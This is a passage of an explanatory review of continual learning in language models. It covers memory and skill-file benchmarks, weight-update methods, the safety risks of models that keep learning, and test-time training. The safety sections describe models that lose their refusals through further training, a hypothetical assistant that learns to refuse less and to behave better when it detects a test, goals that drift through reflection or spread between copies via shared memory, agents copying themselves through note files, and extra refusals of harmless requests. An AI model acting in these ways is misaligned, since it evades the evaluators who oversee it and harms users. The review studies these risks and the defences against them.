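where *r*₁ is the average reward with experience, *r*₀ the average reward without it and *r*max the highest possible. If a model scores 0.40 from a fresh start and 0.55 with experience, and the maximum is 1, its gain is 25%.

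| Model and method | Gain | Cost of a run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, full history | 25.4% ± 3.6 | $30.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, with compaction | 23.9% ± 5.7 | $38.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, notepad | 18.2% ± 3.4 | $31.50 |
| GPT-5.4, Mem0 | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18.30 |
| GPT-5.4, full history | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18.40 |
| GPT-5.4, ACE playbook | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $62.80 |
| GPT-5.4, notepad | 7.8% ± 3.0 | $14.30 |

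The best system captured about a quarter of the possible improvement. Asawa and colleagues conclude that a plain history beats dedicated memory systems. It did beat the playbook and the notepad, but with GPT-5.4, Mem0 matched the full history on gain and cost, with a somewhat lower overall reward. Compaction also lost little. The sequences were only tens of questions long, which favours full histories, since memory systems are most useful once the history no longer fits in the context window.

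Keeping a full history did not ensure that systems used it well. They often kept relying on early, wrong conclusions after feedback had shown that their answers were wrong. They also gave too much weight to the most recent examples. The researchers separately measured each system's performance on the first question after conditions changed, when it had only its earlier experience to use. GPT-5.4 with a full history showed almost no benefit on those questions. Its gains came from repeated practice under unchanged conditions, even though the earlier lessons were still in its context.

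The results also count against the idea that scaling alone will produce this kind of learning. With full histories, Gemini 3 Flash gained 16.4%, while the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro gained only 6.2%. Claude Opus 4.7 gained 19.5%, less than the cheaper Sonnet 4.6, though that difference could be due to chance. More capable models evidently do not always learn more from their context. The newest model in the comparison dates from April 2026, so later ones may do better.

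ContinualSkillBench covers longer sequences and measures more directly what written notes add. It has 100 tasks in each of five fields (healthcare, law, mathematics, finance and office work), arranged from easy to hard so that skills from earlier tasks are useful in later ones. Finance, for example, runs from basic calculations through market analysis to strategic decisions. After each task the agent sees an evaluation and may write or revise skill files. Guan and colleagues compared this setup with a fresh start on every task, using GPT-4o, GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.7. Among tasks where both runs produced a valid answer, experience raised the average score in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and field, and the overall relative improvement was 16.9%. Opus scored highest from a fresh start and improved least.

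The researchers then ran GPT-5.3-Codex through law, finance and healthcare again with the same history and feedback, but did not let it write skill files. It averaged 0.605, compared with 0.602 with the files and 0.466 from a fresh start. On average, the files added nothing to what the model gained from its history. But they helped when a task needed an exact procedure, raising the score from 0.25 to 0.50 on healthcare tasks that a program checked. On open-ended answers, which another language model graded, the files lowered scores in all three fields, perhaps because they had recorded what had scored well with earlier graders.

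Models also differed in what they wrote. GPT-4o accumulated 384 skill files and GPT-5.3-Codex 205, yet GPT-4o used its files less often. GPT-4o tended to write a narrow file for each task, while GPT-5.3-Codex merged related lessons. Guan and colleagues also cite earlier work in which agents did much better with skill files written by human experts. These findings suggest that models can use written lessons well but are still poor at writing them. This fits the diagnosis made by proponents of written memory, and gives some support to the hope that note-taking will improve as models do.

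### Notes against changes to the weights

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* tested systems that change their weights, which neither benchmark did. It compared eight methods on Qwen3-8B, an openly available model with 8 billion weights. Two of the methods change only text. GEPA repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions and keeps the versions that score best, and ACE builds its playbook. Four methods retrain all the weights. One uses standard reinforcement learning, one uses standard fine-tuning, and two use *self-distillation*, in which the model learns partly from its own earlier outputs. The last two compress material, one into a small add-on and the other into temporary weight changes.

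The researchers first trained the model on three unrelated skills in turn: calling software tools, answering finance questions and answering biology questions. GEPA improved finance scores by almost 40%, but lost nearly all of that gain after moving on to biology. Self-distillation fine-tuning, which trains each new version of the model to answer more like the previous one, was the only method to finish at or above its starting score on all three skills.

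This result is weaker evidence against notes than it appears, because the experiment made GEPA fit three unrelated jobs into one set of instructions. A practical system would keep separate finance and biology files and load whichever it needed, which is the purpose of skill files. The experiment does show what can happen when a system keeps rewriting a single document, as some memory products do.

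The next test used facts that changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026. After each interval, the methods received 500 changed facts, and the researchers tested the model on both changed and unchanged facts. The score was the share of answers that had enough words in common with the correct answer. GEPA did best on the changed facts, reaching 0.24, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. Self-distillation fine-tuning caused a larger drop on unchanged facts, from about 0.30 to 0.15. Several methods seemed to reduce accuracy on old facts when they took in new ones, though the standard reinforcement-learning method improved on the changed facts without this trade-off.

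In an appendix to the same paper, the trade-off largely disappears for the other methods too. Many of the "changed facts" were only cosmetic edits, such as reformatted lists, and nearly correct answers got no credit, so the researchers filtered out those edits and allowed partial credit. Self-distillation then preserved the unchanged facts, and most methods learned almost nothing new. The two exceptions, which both used a reward signal to change weights, scored about 0.22 on the last set of changed facts, compared with 0.17 for the untrained model. This small improvement comes from a single run.

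None of the eight methods could look up a fact. An assistant with a stored copy of the current Wikipedia page would presumably have answered most of these questions, and written memory works best for retrieving facts. The comparison therefore leaves out the strongest version of the position it tests.

In a third test, the model read companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020, one year at a time, and predicted whether each share price would rise over the next 30 days. Both text-only methods got worse at predicting later years, while self-distillation fine-tuning rose to about 62%. GEPA had written general advice about financial analysis that did not carry over. The link between reports and share prices might be hard to put into words, since each report carries only a faint signal. But each year had only 50 test reports, and toward the end of the sequence only one future year was left to test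 on, so chance alone could shift a score by about 7 percentage points either way.

The last test is closest to office work. An agent used a copy of Gmail to carry out chains of steps, such as creating a label, renaming it, and applying it to a particular message. A playbook raised a 32-billion-weight model's success rate on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-weight model on a stronger agent's successful runs raised that model's success rate from zero to 40.0%. Both methods helped, but the results don't show which works better, because the models differ and the fine-tuned one had a stronger agent to copy.

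The fine-tuned model succeeded on 60% of single steps and 6.7% of ten-step chains. The paper attributes this decline partly to the growing history the model must track, but the decline is weak evidence that long contexts harmed the model, because ten steps in a row are harder than one even for an agent that forgets nothing. If each step had an independent 60% chance of success, a model would complete 22% of three-step chains and 0.6% of ten-step chains. The fine-tuned model did better at both lengths, completing about twice as many three-step chains as this estimate predicts.

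Overall, the paper concludes that rewriting prompts is not enough in most settings and that some changes need to be learned in the weights. Its results support this for small models and single prompts. They provide less evidence about a leading model with searchable notes, and the paper warns that larger models, or models that reason before they answer, may behave differently.

Text is not always cheaper than training, either. *From a Prompt to Repertoires* (2026) totals the cost of taking the same 8-billion-weight model through a three-stage sequence. GEPA cost $23.52, ordinary fine-tuning $36.40, the ACE playbook $46.48, self-distillation fine-tuning $81.20 and the standard reinforcement-learning method $151.20. A note also adds to the cost of every later request that loads it, while a change to the weights does not, so a lesson the system uses constantly might be cheaper to train in.

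### Whether the 2026 prediction came true

Whether the two forecasts from Anthropic came true depends on their wording. In August 2025 Amodei said there was "some evidence" that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems", and Douglas predicted that it "gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. Transformer, which quotes both, reports that the remarks led some people online to wonder whether Anthropic's researchers knew something others did not.

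"Satisfying" could mean many things. *Implications of continual learning for LLM agents* treats continual learning as a matter of degree and counts CLAUDE.md and skill files as early forms of it. By that standard, developers had a working version early in the year. The essay does not claim that these early forms are complete, and it still ranks learning in a very long context below weight changes that last indefinitely.

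*What are the real problems of continual learning?* sets a higher bar, that a system keep improving throughout its existence, and finds that most current AI systems do not meet it. For instance, someone who writes a paper with a model's help has to supply that paper again before the model can help with a sequel, unless the system has kept notes. Patel's bar is a model he could employ as a video editor, which he still did not have in late November 2026. The 25% gain that Asawa and colleagues measured in mid-2026 also falls well short of a solution.

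By late November 2026, Douglas's prediction had come true only in the sense that products remembered things and benefited from it. Models still did not learn a job roughly as a person does. Amodei's remark is harder to judge, because a problem can be easier than it looks and still take more than a year to solve. Neither man, in the words quoted, says whether the solution would lie in weights or in notes, so their forecasts don't help much in deciding between Lambert and Patel.

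### New ideas that build on one another

The most serious doubt about written memory concerns knowledge that is more than a list of facts. In *Why We Need Continual Learning*, the venture capital firm a16z accepts that context is enough when the answer or its pieces already exist somewhere. It sees a strong case for updating weights when a problem requires real discovery, when an opponent is adapting, as in computer security, or when the knowledge is too tacit to put into words. The firm invests in companies that might sell such systems, but its argument does not depend on these investments.

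A new branch of mathematics might have 200 new concepts, most of them defined in terms of the others. A mathematician who has worked in it for years can think with the 200th concept directly. A model that has only the definitions in its context window must work out what that concept means from the other 199 each time it uses it, with a fixed amount of computation per token. More notes would give the model more theorems to quote but wouldn't make it more fluent. If jobs are like this, a model with a year of excellent notes would still lack the fluency that people gain through practice. *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* also treats learning in context as less capable than training the weights.

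A reader of that essay asked in a comment why learning in context should rank below training. Some researchers have conjectured that ordinary training approximates Bayesian learning, the ideal way to revise beliefs in light of evidence, and others have conjectured the same about learning in context. If both are right, anyone who ranks context lower has to show either that it approximates Bayesian learning less closely or that it has a limit that training avoids.

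The fixed computation per token is a plausible limit, but models can partly get around it by reasoning in writing before they answer. This lets them use more computation on a hard question, and they can store the conclusions for next time. If the concepts come from a published branch of mathematics, the next version of the model could also learn them in its ordinary training. That would not help with one company's private methods, because the developer may never be allowed to use the company's documents.

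A little evidence on this point comes from the hardest task in *Continual Learning Bench*, in which a model must draw lessons from a series of disease studies, each with its own misleading correlations. Experts judged that the underlying pattern was learnable. Every system scored close to zero and seemed to fall for the false correlations, although the earlier studies were available in its history or notes. The objection predicts this result, but nobody has tried a weight-updating system on the same task, so it may be too hard for current models, however they store what they have read.

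### An experiment that would decide between them

The missing comparison would give one strong open-weight model a long stream of work, such as a year of an accounting firm's correspondence. The stream should be several times longer than the context window and include isolated facts, procedures and some concepts that depend on one another. The firm should also change a few of its rules halfway through.

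The researchers would run five copies of the model, each with the same total budget. One would start every task fresh. Another would keep as much of its history as fit in its context window. A third would write and search its own notes, and a fourth would use notes that a human expert had written from the same stream. A fifth would update its weights and have no notes. All five would then face new tasks from the same firm, and the researchers would calculate each copy's gain over the one that started fresh.

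If the model's own notes worked as well as the weight updates even after the history no longer fit in the context window, Lambert and Mowshowitz would be right about most practical work. If the model's notes did worse but the expert's did not, the problem would be how models write notes, and developers could train them to write better ones without changing the weights after release. If even the expert's notes did worse on the interdependent concepts, the result would favour Patel, because no improvement in note-taking would close the gap.

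Much of what this comparison needs already exists. Asawa and colleagues' benchmark accepts any learning method, and they hope to add systems that update weights. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* has published code for several such systems. A poor result for the weight-updating copy would be less conclusive than a good one, since it might only mean that current update methods are bad.

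## The case that a model which keeps learning is harder to keep safe

Researchers designed most of today's safety methods for models that stay the same. If a model keeps learning, earlier test results may no longer apply to it. Suppose a developer tests a model in January and finds that it refuses to help someone falsify an invoice. An accounting firm then lets the model update its weights from the firm's work for a year. By December, the model may draft invoices much better, but it may no longer refuse to help falsify them.

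### Safety training as the last step

Before release, a developer trains a model to refuse dangerous requests and then tests whether it does. A model that stops learning at release gets no further training that could undo this work. Subramani, Arike and colleagues (2026), in *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, call this the "last-mover advantage" of safety measures. Continual learning removes this advantage because customers' work continues to shape the model after its safety training has ended.

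The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) illustrates the problem with an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot. Its developer releases it after evaluators confirm that it refuses to write malware. Its weights then change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Security researchers discuss software flaws with it for legitimate reasons, so it gets better at exploiting such flaws. Other users object when it refuses a request. Most of them are honest developers trying to finish a job, so it learns that giving in usually works out well. After six months it knows more about attacks and refuses less often, although nobody intended this. It might also learn to be more careful when a conversation resembles a test, in which case a new evaluation would miss the change.

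Developers test a model for its *system card*, a published report on its abilities and risks, and shape its behaviour with reinforcement learning. Stephanie Chan argues in *What happens after we solve continual learning?* that both methods assume the model stays the same. Developers use them before release, and they cost too much to repeat constantly. Chan imagines every Fortune 500 company with its own model, updated every minute, which would produce 720,000 new versions a day.

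Cheaper tests would not fully solve this. If a developer keeps running the same tests on a model that is still learning, the model may adapt to them, especially if the results feed back into its training. But the argument depends heavily on the factors Chan lists, which are how many models there are, how often they change and by how much. A company that updated one shared model every week could do a fair amount of testing each time.

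A long memory makes a model harder to test even if its weights never change. Developers can now run a model through thousands of simulated situations automatically and look for bad behaviour. But an agent that has worked for months may act on a long chain of events, such as a correction, a complaint about the correction and a note written in response. Evaluators can fill a test memory with as much text as a real one, but Subramani and colleagues doubt that evaluators can easily reproduce such chains. Evaluators could instead test the deployed agent at intervals, though this would be expensive.

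Some developers also remove dangerous material from the pretraining data so the model never learns it. According to research that Subramani and colleagues cite, this is the strongest current defence against people who fine-tune a model for harmful purposes. But a continual learner could pick up the missing material after release. A malicious user could supply it one piece at a time, which is harder to spot than a whole dataset uploaded to a fine-tuning service. If the agent stores what it learns as text, a filter can at least check it.

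### Three ways for goals to change

Subramani and colleagues are most concerned that a model's goals could change after release. They describe three ways for this to happen.

The simplest problem is *training on data that the developer did not choose*. A developer can remove practice tasks that reward bad behaviour, but it has much less control over the work that customers assign. People whose firms reward billable hours can become less honest about their time, and salespeople often get better at manipulation. An invoicing assistant that learned from how quickly customers paid might start to exaggerate the penalties for paying late. One research team has already trained an agent to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs of AI writing.

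Training can also affect behaviour that seems unrelated to it. Researchers have fine-tuned models on one specific kind of bad behaviour and then seen them misbehave in other contexts, an effect known as *emergent misalignment*. OpenAI reported a similar but harmless effect in 2026. It had rewarded a model for a "Nerdy" conversational personality, and Pacchiardi and colleagues note that this made the model more likely to mention goblins.

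The goblins came from rewarding a chosen personality, so they are not an example of continual learning going wrong. But they suggest that a developer can choose a reward and still fail to foresee its effects. The developer would be even less likely to foresee the effects of rewards supplied by thousands of customers. Goblins are also easy to notice, whereas a model could become slightly less candid about late fees for a long time before anyone noticed.

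The second possibility is that a continual learner reasons its way to an odd view of its purpose, stores that conclusion in its notes or weights, and acts on it from then on.

Subramani and colleagues expect such reflection to produce what the AI researcher Richard Ngo calls *value systematization*, in which an agent comes to see its old values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. Utilitarians, for instance, start with roughly the same moral intuitions as other people and end up caring mainly about total welfare. This kind of reasoning has led people to care about animals. Taken to an extreme, it could also lead someone to conclude that killing everyone would be good because it would end all suffering.

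A model might start to reflect on its values because they conflict, as when an honest answer would be unhelpful. Its developer might also encourage it to reflect. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic hopes that Claude will examine its core values and find that it endorses them. A change in the model's picture of the world could also prompt reflection. The philosopher Derek Parfit concluded that personal identity consists of nothing beyond psychological continuity, and then argued that it makes little sense to care greatly about one's own future and not at all about other people's. A model that valued conscious beings might decide that consciousness does not exist, and then have to work out what, if anything, it still valued.

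Other researchers have told Subramani and colleagues that they do not expect reflection to change an agent's main goals, because an agent can think about how to reach a goal without asking whether the goal is worth reaching. Subramani and colleagues reply that any long plan contains smaller goals, and that a capable agent will already be in the habit of asking whether each of those is worth pursuing, because it has to. That is plausible, but it does not show that the agent would question its main goals too. This route has the least evidence of the three, since Subramani and colleagues cite no experiment in which reflection lastingly changed a model's main goals.

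The last is *spread between copies through shared memory*. Copies of a model now influence each other mostly through people. The writer Adele Lopez has described what she calls "spiral personas", chatbot characters that persuade users to call them up in new chats and post the prompts that produce them. Copies that shared a memory would not need people to pass anything between them. Claude Code agents working on the same task already share one CLAUDE.md file.

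Alex Mallen, another AI safety researcher, argues that some values are especially likely to spread this way. Unlike a copy that only wants to finish an invoice, a copy that wants long-term influence has a reason to write its values where later copies will read them. Over time the shared memory would fill up with the values of copies that want such influence, and Mallen thinks most of these values are dangerous. The three processes could also build on one another. An agent might pick up a bad habit at work, turn it into a general principle by reflecting on it, and pass the principle on.

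All of these risks are much worse if updates are *unbounded*, meaning the model can drift arbitrarily far from the checkpoint its developer tested, and if nobody can read what it has learned. Text files are readable, but an agent whose lessons are all in files could copy itself by copying the files, without stealing any weights. Subramani and colleagues still consider unreadable shared memory the greater danger.

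### What further training does to refusals

The best experimental evidence is on whether a model that has learned to refuse harmful requests still refuses them after more training on harmless material, which is a narrower question than what happens to its goals.

Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, tested a single round of such training. They first trained three models with 2 to 7 billion weights on 10,000 examples to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones that sound alarming. They then fine-tuned the models on an ordinary task and measured the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer. For Llama 2 7B, the rate was 66.0% after fine-tuning on 5,000 school mathematics problems, 46.4% after programming exercises, and 6.2% after labelling film reviews as positive or negative.

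A fairly cheap remedy removed almost all of this damage. The researchers kept a few hundred safety examples, together with the scores that the original model had assigned to each possible next word, and minimised

task error + λ · ‖*f*(*x*) − *z*‖²

where *f*(*x*) is the current model's scores on a saved example, *z* is the original model's scores, and λ sets how much the match matters. After the mathematics problems, the attack success rate was 0.5%, and accuracy on mathematics was 22.0% compared with 24.8% for ordinary fine-tuning. When a tenth of the new training examples were deliberately harmful, the rate was 2.3% with the remedy and 76.7% without it. The protected model did become more timid, and refused 14.4% of harmless requests that sounded suspicious, compared with 1.3% for the unprotected one.

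In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained three newer models on four tasks in a row: following general instructions, school mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. Before this training, Qwen2.5 7B gave unsafe answers to 2.1% of harmful requests and Llama 3.1 8B to 3.2%. Across the four stages, their rates averaged 36.7% and 44.2%. The smaller Qwen3 4B averaged 16.6%. The rates differed widely between stages, and the averages do not show whether the damage kept growing.

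The study found that training did the most harm on examples that would change the weights far more than others. These examples tended to have very short answers, about 12 tokens on average, such as the label in a classification task. The models had learned to answer at greater length, so a one-word answer required a large correction. When Bach and colleagues trained only on examples that called for a moderate change, the average attack success rates fell to 10.2% for Qwen2.5, 18.3% for Llama 3.1 and 6.0% for Qwen3. Data from ordinary office work could easily be full of one-word answers, such as the expense category for each receipt.

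In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) show most clearly how damage builds up. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on one subject after another, with 5,000 examples of each, and calculated a safety score after every round. The score averages the model's refusal rate, truthfulness and freedom from social bias, with 100 as the best possible result.

| Method | Start | Medicine | Law | Code | Finance | Science |
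|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 91.4 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
| With 10% safety examples mixed in | 91.4 | 82.5 | 73.8 | 64.8 | 57.2 | 50.9 |
| SafeAnchor | 91.4 | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 |

The order of the first three subjects hardly mattered. In all six orders, ordinary fine-tuning left the model's score between 40.5 and 44.9. The score of a second model, Mistral 7B Instruct, fell from 88.7 to 39.2 over the same three subjects.

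The downward trend is easier to trust than the exact scores. An average of 91.4 over three measures requires a truthfulness score of at least 74, but Bach and colleagues report about 38 to 43 on the same truthfulness test for newer models after fine-tuning. The two teams may have scored the test differently.

### How closely the experiments resemble deployment

None of these studies involved a deployed model learning from its users. The models had at most 8 billion weights, and some were years old. Each round used thousands of examples of a single kind of task, whereas a shared assistant would be given many kinds of work mixed together. A law firm's private model would be a closer match, especially if the firm trained it on contracts one month and billing the next.

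Larger models might do better or worse. Guo and colleagues cite research in which larger models reverted more strongly toward their pretrained behaviour. But Chan says catastrophic forgetting has become less of a problem because large models have more capacity and their skills interfere less with one another. She also describes a somewhat larger model, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20b (about 20 billion weights), which someone turned back into a plain text predictor by training it on a small collection of web pages. That was deliberate, so it is only weak evidence about accidental change.

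The experiments also used fixed training datasets, so they did not test what happens when a model's answers influence what its users send it next, as they would in deployment. They measured behaviour such as refusals and truthfulness, which can deteriorate without any change in the model's goals.

The results show that harmless training can destroy safety behaviour, so developers cannot assume it will survive. They do not reliably show how quickly a leading commercial model would lose it, especially because its developer would probably use at least one of the known remedies.

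### Testing where a model might go

Pacchiardi and colleagues mainly propose that evaluators try to work out in advance what a model that keeps changing might become. They want evaluations to follow a system's *trajectory*, the path its abilities and tendencies take as it learns.

They propose running many copies of a system through long simulated deployments, which they call *sandboxes*. For an invoicing assistant, a hundred copies might each work through a simulated year with different customers. Some customers would follow a script, some would be AI models that reacted to the assistant's replies, and some would try to corrupt it. In other runs, the assistant would choose its own next step. Every simulated month, the evaluators would pause each copy's learning and give it a full set of tests.

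The results would show which kinds of behaviour the assistant could develop and how often ordinary use led to bad ones. They would also provide data for training a *predictive monitor*, a second system that forecasts the assistant's later behaviour from its current state and upcoming inputs. If the monitor predicted bad behaviour, the developer could intervene before it occurred. Researchers have built a small version for in-context learning, which predicts how a language model's behaviour changes as evidence accumulates in its context window.

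Pacchiardi and colleagues concede that the plan could fail for reasons familiar from the study of physical systems. The forecasts only work if similar starting points lead to similar results. In a chaotic system such as the weather, a small initial difference δ₀ grows after *t* steps to roughly

δ₀ · e^(λ*t*)

where λ measures how quickly nearby paths separate. If λ were 0.1 per session, the difference would grow tenfold about every 23 sessions. Measuring the starting state ten times more accurately would therefore extend the useful forecast by only 23 sessions. Nobody knows whether systems that keep learning behave like this.

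A system might also have several stable patterns of behaviour, and the sandbox might reveal only some of them. Suppose an assistant writes a note that customers dislike payment reminders. It stops sending reminders, so it never sees a customer respond well to one and never corrects the note. A hundred simulated assistants might never write that note, even though one in real use does. Sandbox tests can therefore prove that a bad pattern exists but can't rule one out, however many runs go well. An attacker could search for inputs that the sandbox missed. The system might also behave differently if it recognised that it was in a sandbox.

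The paper proposes starting tests on current systems and using the results to design more predictable ones. A developer could choose a *contractive* update rule, which makes nearby paths move closer together as learning continues. It could also stop a system from learning beyond the point that forecasts can reliably reach, or pause and reverse its learning when a monitor's confidence drops. Developers would have to do all of this voluntarily. The paper reports no sandbox runs, so it is uncertain whether the monitors would work on a general-purpose model.

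### The proposed safeguards

Subramani and colleagues would prefer agents to keep what they learn in text that people can read. A reviewer could then look for worrying changes in an agent's aims and delete the notes responsible. Existing products store notes like this, but none of the three fine-tuning studies tests whether reviewers would catch a change in goals by reading the notes. An agent's notes might also leave out its real reasons for acting, and researchers have only begun to propose ways to check for that.

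The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests setting a measurable limit on how far a model may drift from the checkpoint that evaluators tested, and evaluating it again if it exceeds that limit. Two of the fine-tuning studies tried something similar. Bach and colleagues added a penalty for moving away from the original model's answers, but it barely helped. The average attack success rate fell from 36.7% to 33.5% for Qwen2.5 and from 44.2% to 43.6% for Llama 3.1, and it rose slightly for Qwen3. Alssum and colleagues penalised changes in the model's internal representation of each input. This kept the rate below 3% after fine-tuning on the mathematics problems, even when a tenth of the data was harmful, but the rate rose to 55.6% when a fifth was.

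The total distance may matter less than the direction. SafeAnchor first identifies a small set of directions in which changes to the weights have the greatest effect on safety behaviour. If *g* is the update that a training example would normally produce and the columns of *V* are those directions, the method uses

*g* − *VV*ᵀ*g*

which removes the part of the update that lies along them. The model remains free to change in other ways. Applied strictly, this step raised the safety score after three subjects from 43.6 to 79.6, though performance on the subjects themselves fell by 4.4 points. The complete method relaxes the rule where safety matters less and adds other protections. It reached 85.2 at a cost of 1.3 points. Even so, the score still fell by about two points with each new subject, and Guo and colleagues warn that a long enough sequence might use up all the safe directions.

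Another proposal is *repeated character training*, which means repeatedly training a model on the values and personality its developer wants it to have. Subramani and colleagues suggest doing a small amount every day, before the updated model goes back to its users. They give no results from a deployed model. The closest tests mixed safety examples into later training. Saved examples worked very well over one round for Alssum and colleagues, but in the experiment by Guo and colleagues, a 10% share of safety data only slowed the decline over five rounds. The methods differ, so the comparison is rough, but a method that works for one update will not necessarily work for many.

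Chan suggests checks that take little enough compute to run constantly. Small classifiers applied to a model's internal activity can flag harmful requests about as well as a separate language model, with a fraction of the compute. Evaluators can also test for consistency without knowing the right answer. For example, traffic laws may change between 2025 and 2030, but a self-driving car should obey them the same way by day and by night. Nobody had applied either method to continual learners when Chan suggested them, and she doubts that they would be enough.

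Other ideas would require new kinds of models or tools. A developer could keep a model's core values in a part that stays fixed and let the rest learn. Evaluators could check whether the internal mechanisms behind refusals were still intact, perhaps after every batch of updates. A developer could also log what the model learned and when, which would help investigators after an accident. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says that none of the proposals on its own list are "fully developed." In a talk at the ICML machine-learning conference, *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, Chan reports testing a related hypothesis, that a model which can tell from its context which task it is doing may be able to change its weights in a more targeted way and so disturb less of what it already knows.

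For now, the strongest protection may be that companies have reason to be careful. Subramani and colleagues think it somewhat unlikely that a large company would offer the public a model with unbounded and unreadable updates. It might use one internally and periodically release a tested snapshot, much as developers do today. They expect open-source developers to be less cautious, and if their models were much more capable, commercial developers would be under pressure to follow.

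### What alignment might gain

Continual learning could also help with *alignment*, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Overseers could examine an agent's notes as well as its reasoning and actions. One reader, commenting on the essay by Subramani and colleagues, suggested that what an agent chooses to remember might reveal its values more reliably than what it says, because the choice would be harder to fake.

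An agent with a good memory could also explain its past behaviour better. Some developers train models to confess to misbehaviour, but by the time a model has to confess, the software may have removed its earlier reasoning from the context window. An honest model that remembered what it had done could explain why it did it.

Developers could also correct mistakes faster. When a deployed model misbehaves in an unfamiliar situation, they usually add a line to its standing instructions. With continual learning, they could train the model to handle that situation and others like it. Subramani and colleagues are unsure whether methods that work well for teaching skills would work equally well for correcting misbehavior. The results from Alssum and colleagues are somewhat encouraging, since a few hundred examples were enough to preserve refusals through a round of unrelated training.

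Chan points out that forgetting hampers continual learning and also seems to be a large part of why models lose their safety training. A good solution to forgetting might therefore solve both problems. It would not be enough to keep a model safe, because CodeBot could remember all of its safety training and still learn from its users that people are happier when it says yes.

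## Test-time training: changing weights while the model reads

In *test-time training*, a model treats the text it is reading as training data and updates its weights in small steps. When the text ends, the software usually restores the original weights. An assistant reading a long contract this way would adapt part of its network to that contract, then start the next customer's contract with the weights its developer released. The reset prevents much of the long-term drift that worries safety researchers, but it also limits the method's usefulness for continual learning.

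### One token, one small step

Most language models are *Transformers*. For every token they read, they store a *key*, a list of numbers that works like a label, and a *value*, the information stored under that label. To process a new token, they compare it with all the stored keys, a procedure called *attention*. Attention is very good at recalling details, but the work per token grows with the length of the text. *Recurrent* networks instead compress the text into a memory of fixed size, which keeps the work per token constant but loses more information.

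Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)*, proposed using a small model as the fixed-size memory and training it on each token. The small model *f* has its own weights *W*, and its task is to predict a token's value *v* from its key *k*. The *inner loss* is the squared error of that prediction:

ℓ(*W*) = ‖*f*(*k*; *W*) − *v*‖²

The gradient ∇ℓ gives the direction in which the error rises fastest, so each learning step moves the weights the other way:

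*W*new = *W*old − η ∇ℓ(*W*old)

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.

In the simplest case every quantity is a single number and *f* = *Wk*. Suppose *k* = 1, *v* = 2, *W* starts at 0 and η is 0.25. The gradient is 2(*Wk* − *v*)*k* = −4, so *W* moves to 1. If the same pair comes up again, the gradient is −2 and *W* moves to 1.5. A later token can then look up the value with a *query* of 1, and the small model returns 1.5, which is closer to the correct answer of 2 than the 1 it would have returned after the first update.

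Later tokens can overwrite what *W* has stored. If the next token has a key of 1 and a value of 0, the same rule lowers *W* from 1.5 to 0.75. Real keys are long lists of numbers, and pairs with very different keys barely interfere with each other. But a memory of fixed size eventually runs out of room.

Before release, the developer trains the whole network, including the parts that control these steps. This outer training sets how a token is turned into a key, a value and a query, what *W* is at the start of a text, and how large the steps are. The training program runs the inner steps on a practice text, measures how well the network then predicts the next token, and works backward through the steps to adjust the network so that they improve its predictions. The inner steps change only *W*, using only the text at hand. For a contract, the outer training might have taught the network to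 store payment terms under the party they apply to, while the inner steps would record that this customer has 45 days to pay.

Researchers call *W* the *fast weights* and the model's other weights the slow weights. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) describes the fast weights as memory for one sequence. The slow weights stay fixed while the model is in use.

### Layers and puzzles in 2024

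Sun and colleagues trained models with 125 million to 1.3 billion weights and compared them with a Transformer and with Mamba, a modern recurrent network. On texts of 2,000 tokens, the version with the simplest memory did about as well as both. On longer texts it beat Mamba, whose predictions stopped improving after about 16,000 tokens. Predictions from models with the new layers kept improving up to 32,000 tokens, as the Transformer's did.

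One of the smaller experiments shows why the learning steps helped. A 125-million-weight model had a *perplexity* (a measure of uncertainty about the next token, where lower is better) of 14.05 when it calculated every correction from the starting value of *W*. Recalculating from the latest *W* every 16 tokens cut this to 12.35, because each step could then take account of what the memory already held.

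Speed was the main problem, because each step depends on the result of the one before. Processing tokens in groups of 16 helped, and rearranging the arithmetic made training more than five times faster. A more powerful version that used a two-layer network as its memory still spent too much time moving data in and out of the chip's memory.

Other researchers in 2024 trained a model separately for each problem. Each puzzle in the ARC-AGI test shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Akyürek and colleagues built a system that created extra examples by altering a puzzle's pairs and fine-tuned the model on them before it answered, as described in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025). AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that reached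 silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, generated easier versions of each problem and trained on them with reinforcement learning. These systems reset after every problem because the problems are independent.

### Titans and the surprise signal

*Titans* (2025), from Google researchers, combined attention over a limited stretch of recent text with a larger memory whose weights update as the model reads. A third set of weights, which does not depend on the input, holds knowledge about the task.

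Search Engine Journal's *Google's Titans And MIRAS* describes three controls on the memory. A *surprise* signal measures how much new text differs from what the memory predicts, and the memory records surprising text more strongly. In the example with single numbers, this signal is the gradient, which was −4 when the pair first appeared and −2 the second time. *Momentum* keeps the memory recording for a while after a surprise, because the sentences that explain an odd event may not be odd themselves. A forgetting mechanism gradually removes older material.

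The Google researchers claimed that Titans could handle more than 2 million tokens. *Titans Revisited* (2025) reports that they published no code and left several design choices open, so rebuilding Titans meant filling in the gaps. The Titans scores below also come from Google, which compared the model with its successor.

### Blocks that update at different rates

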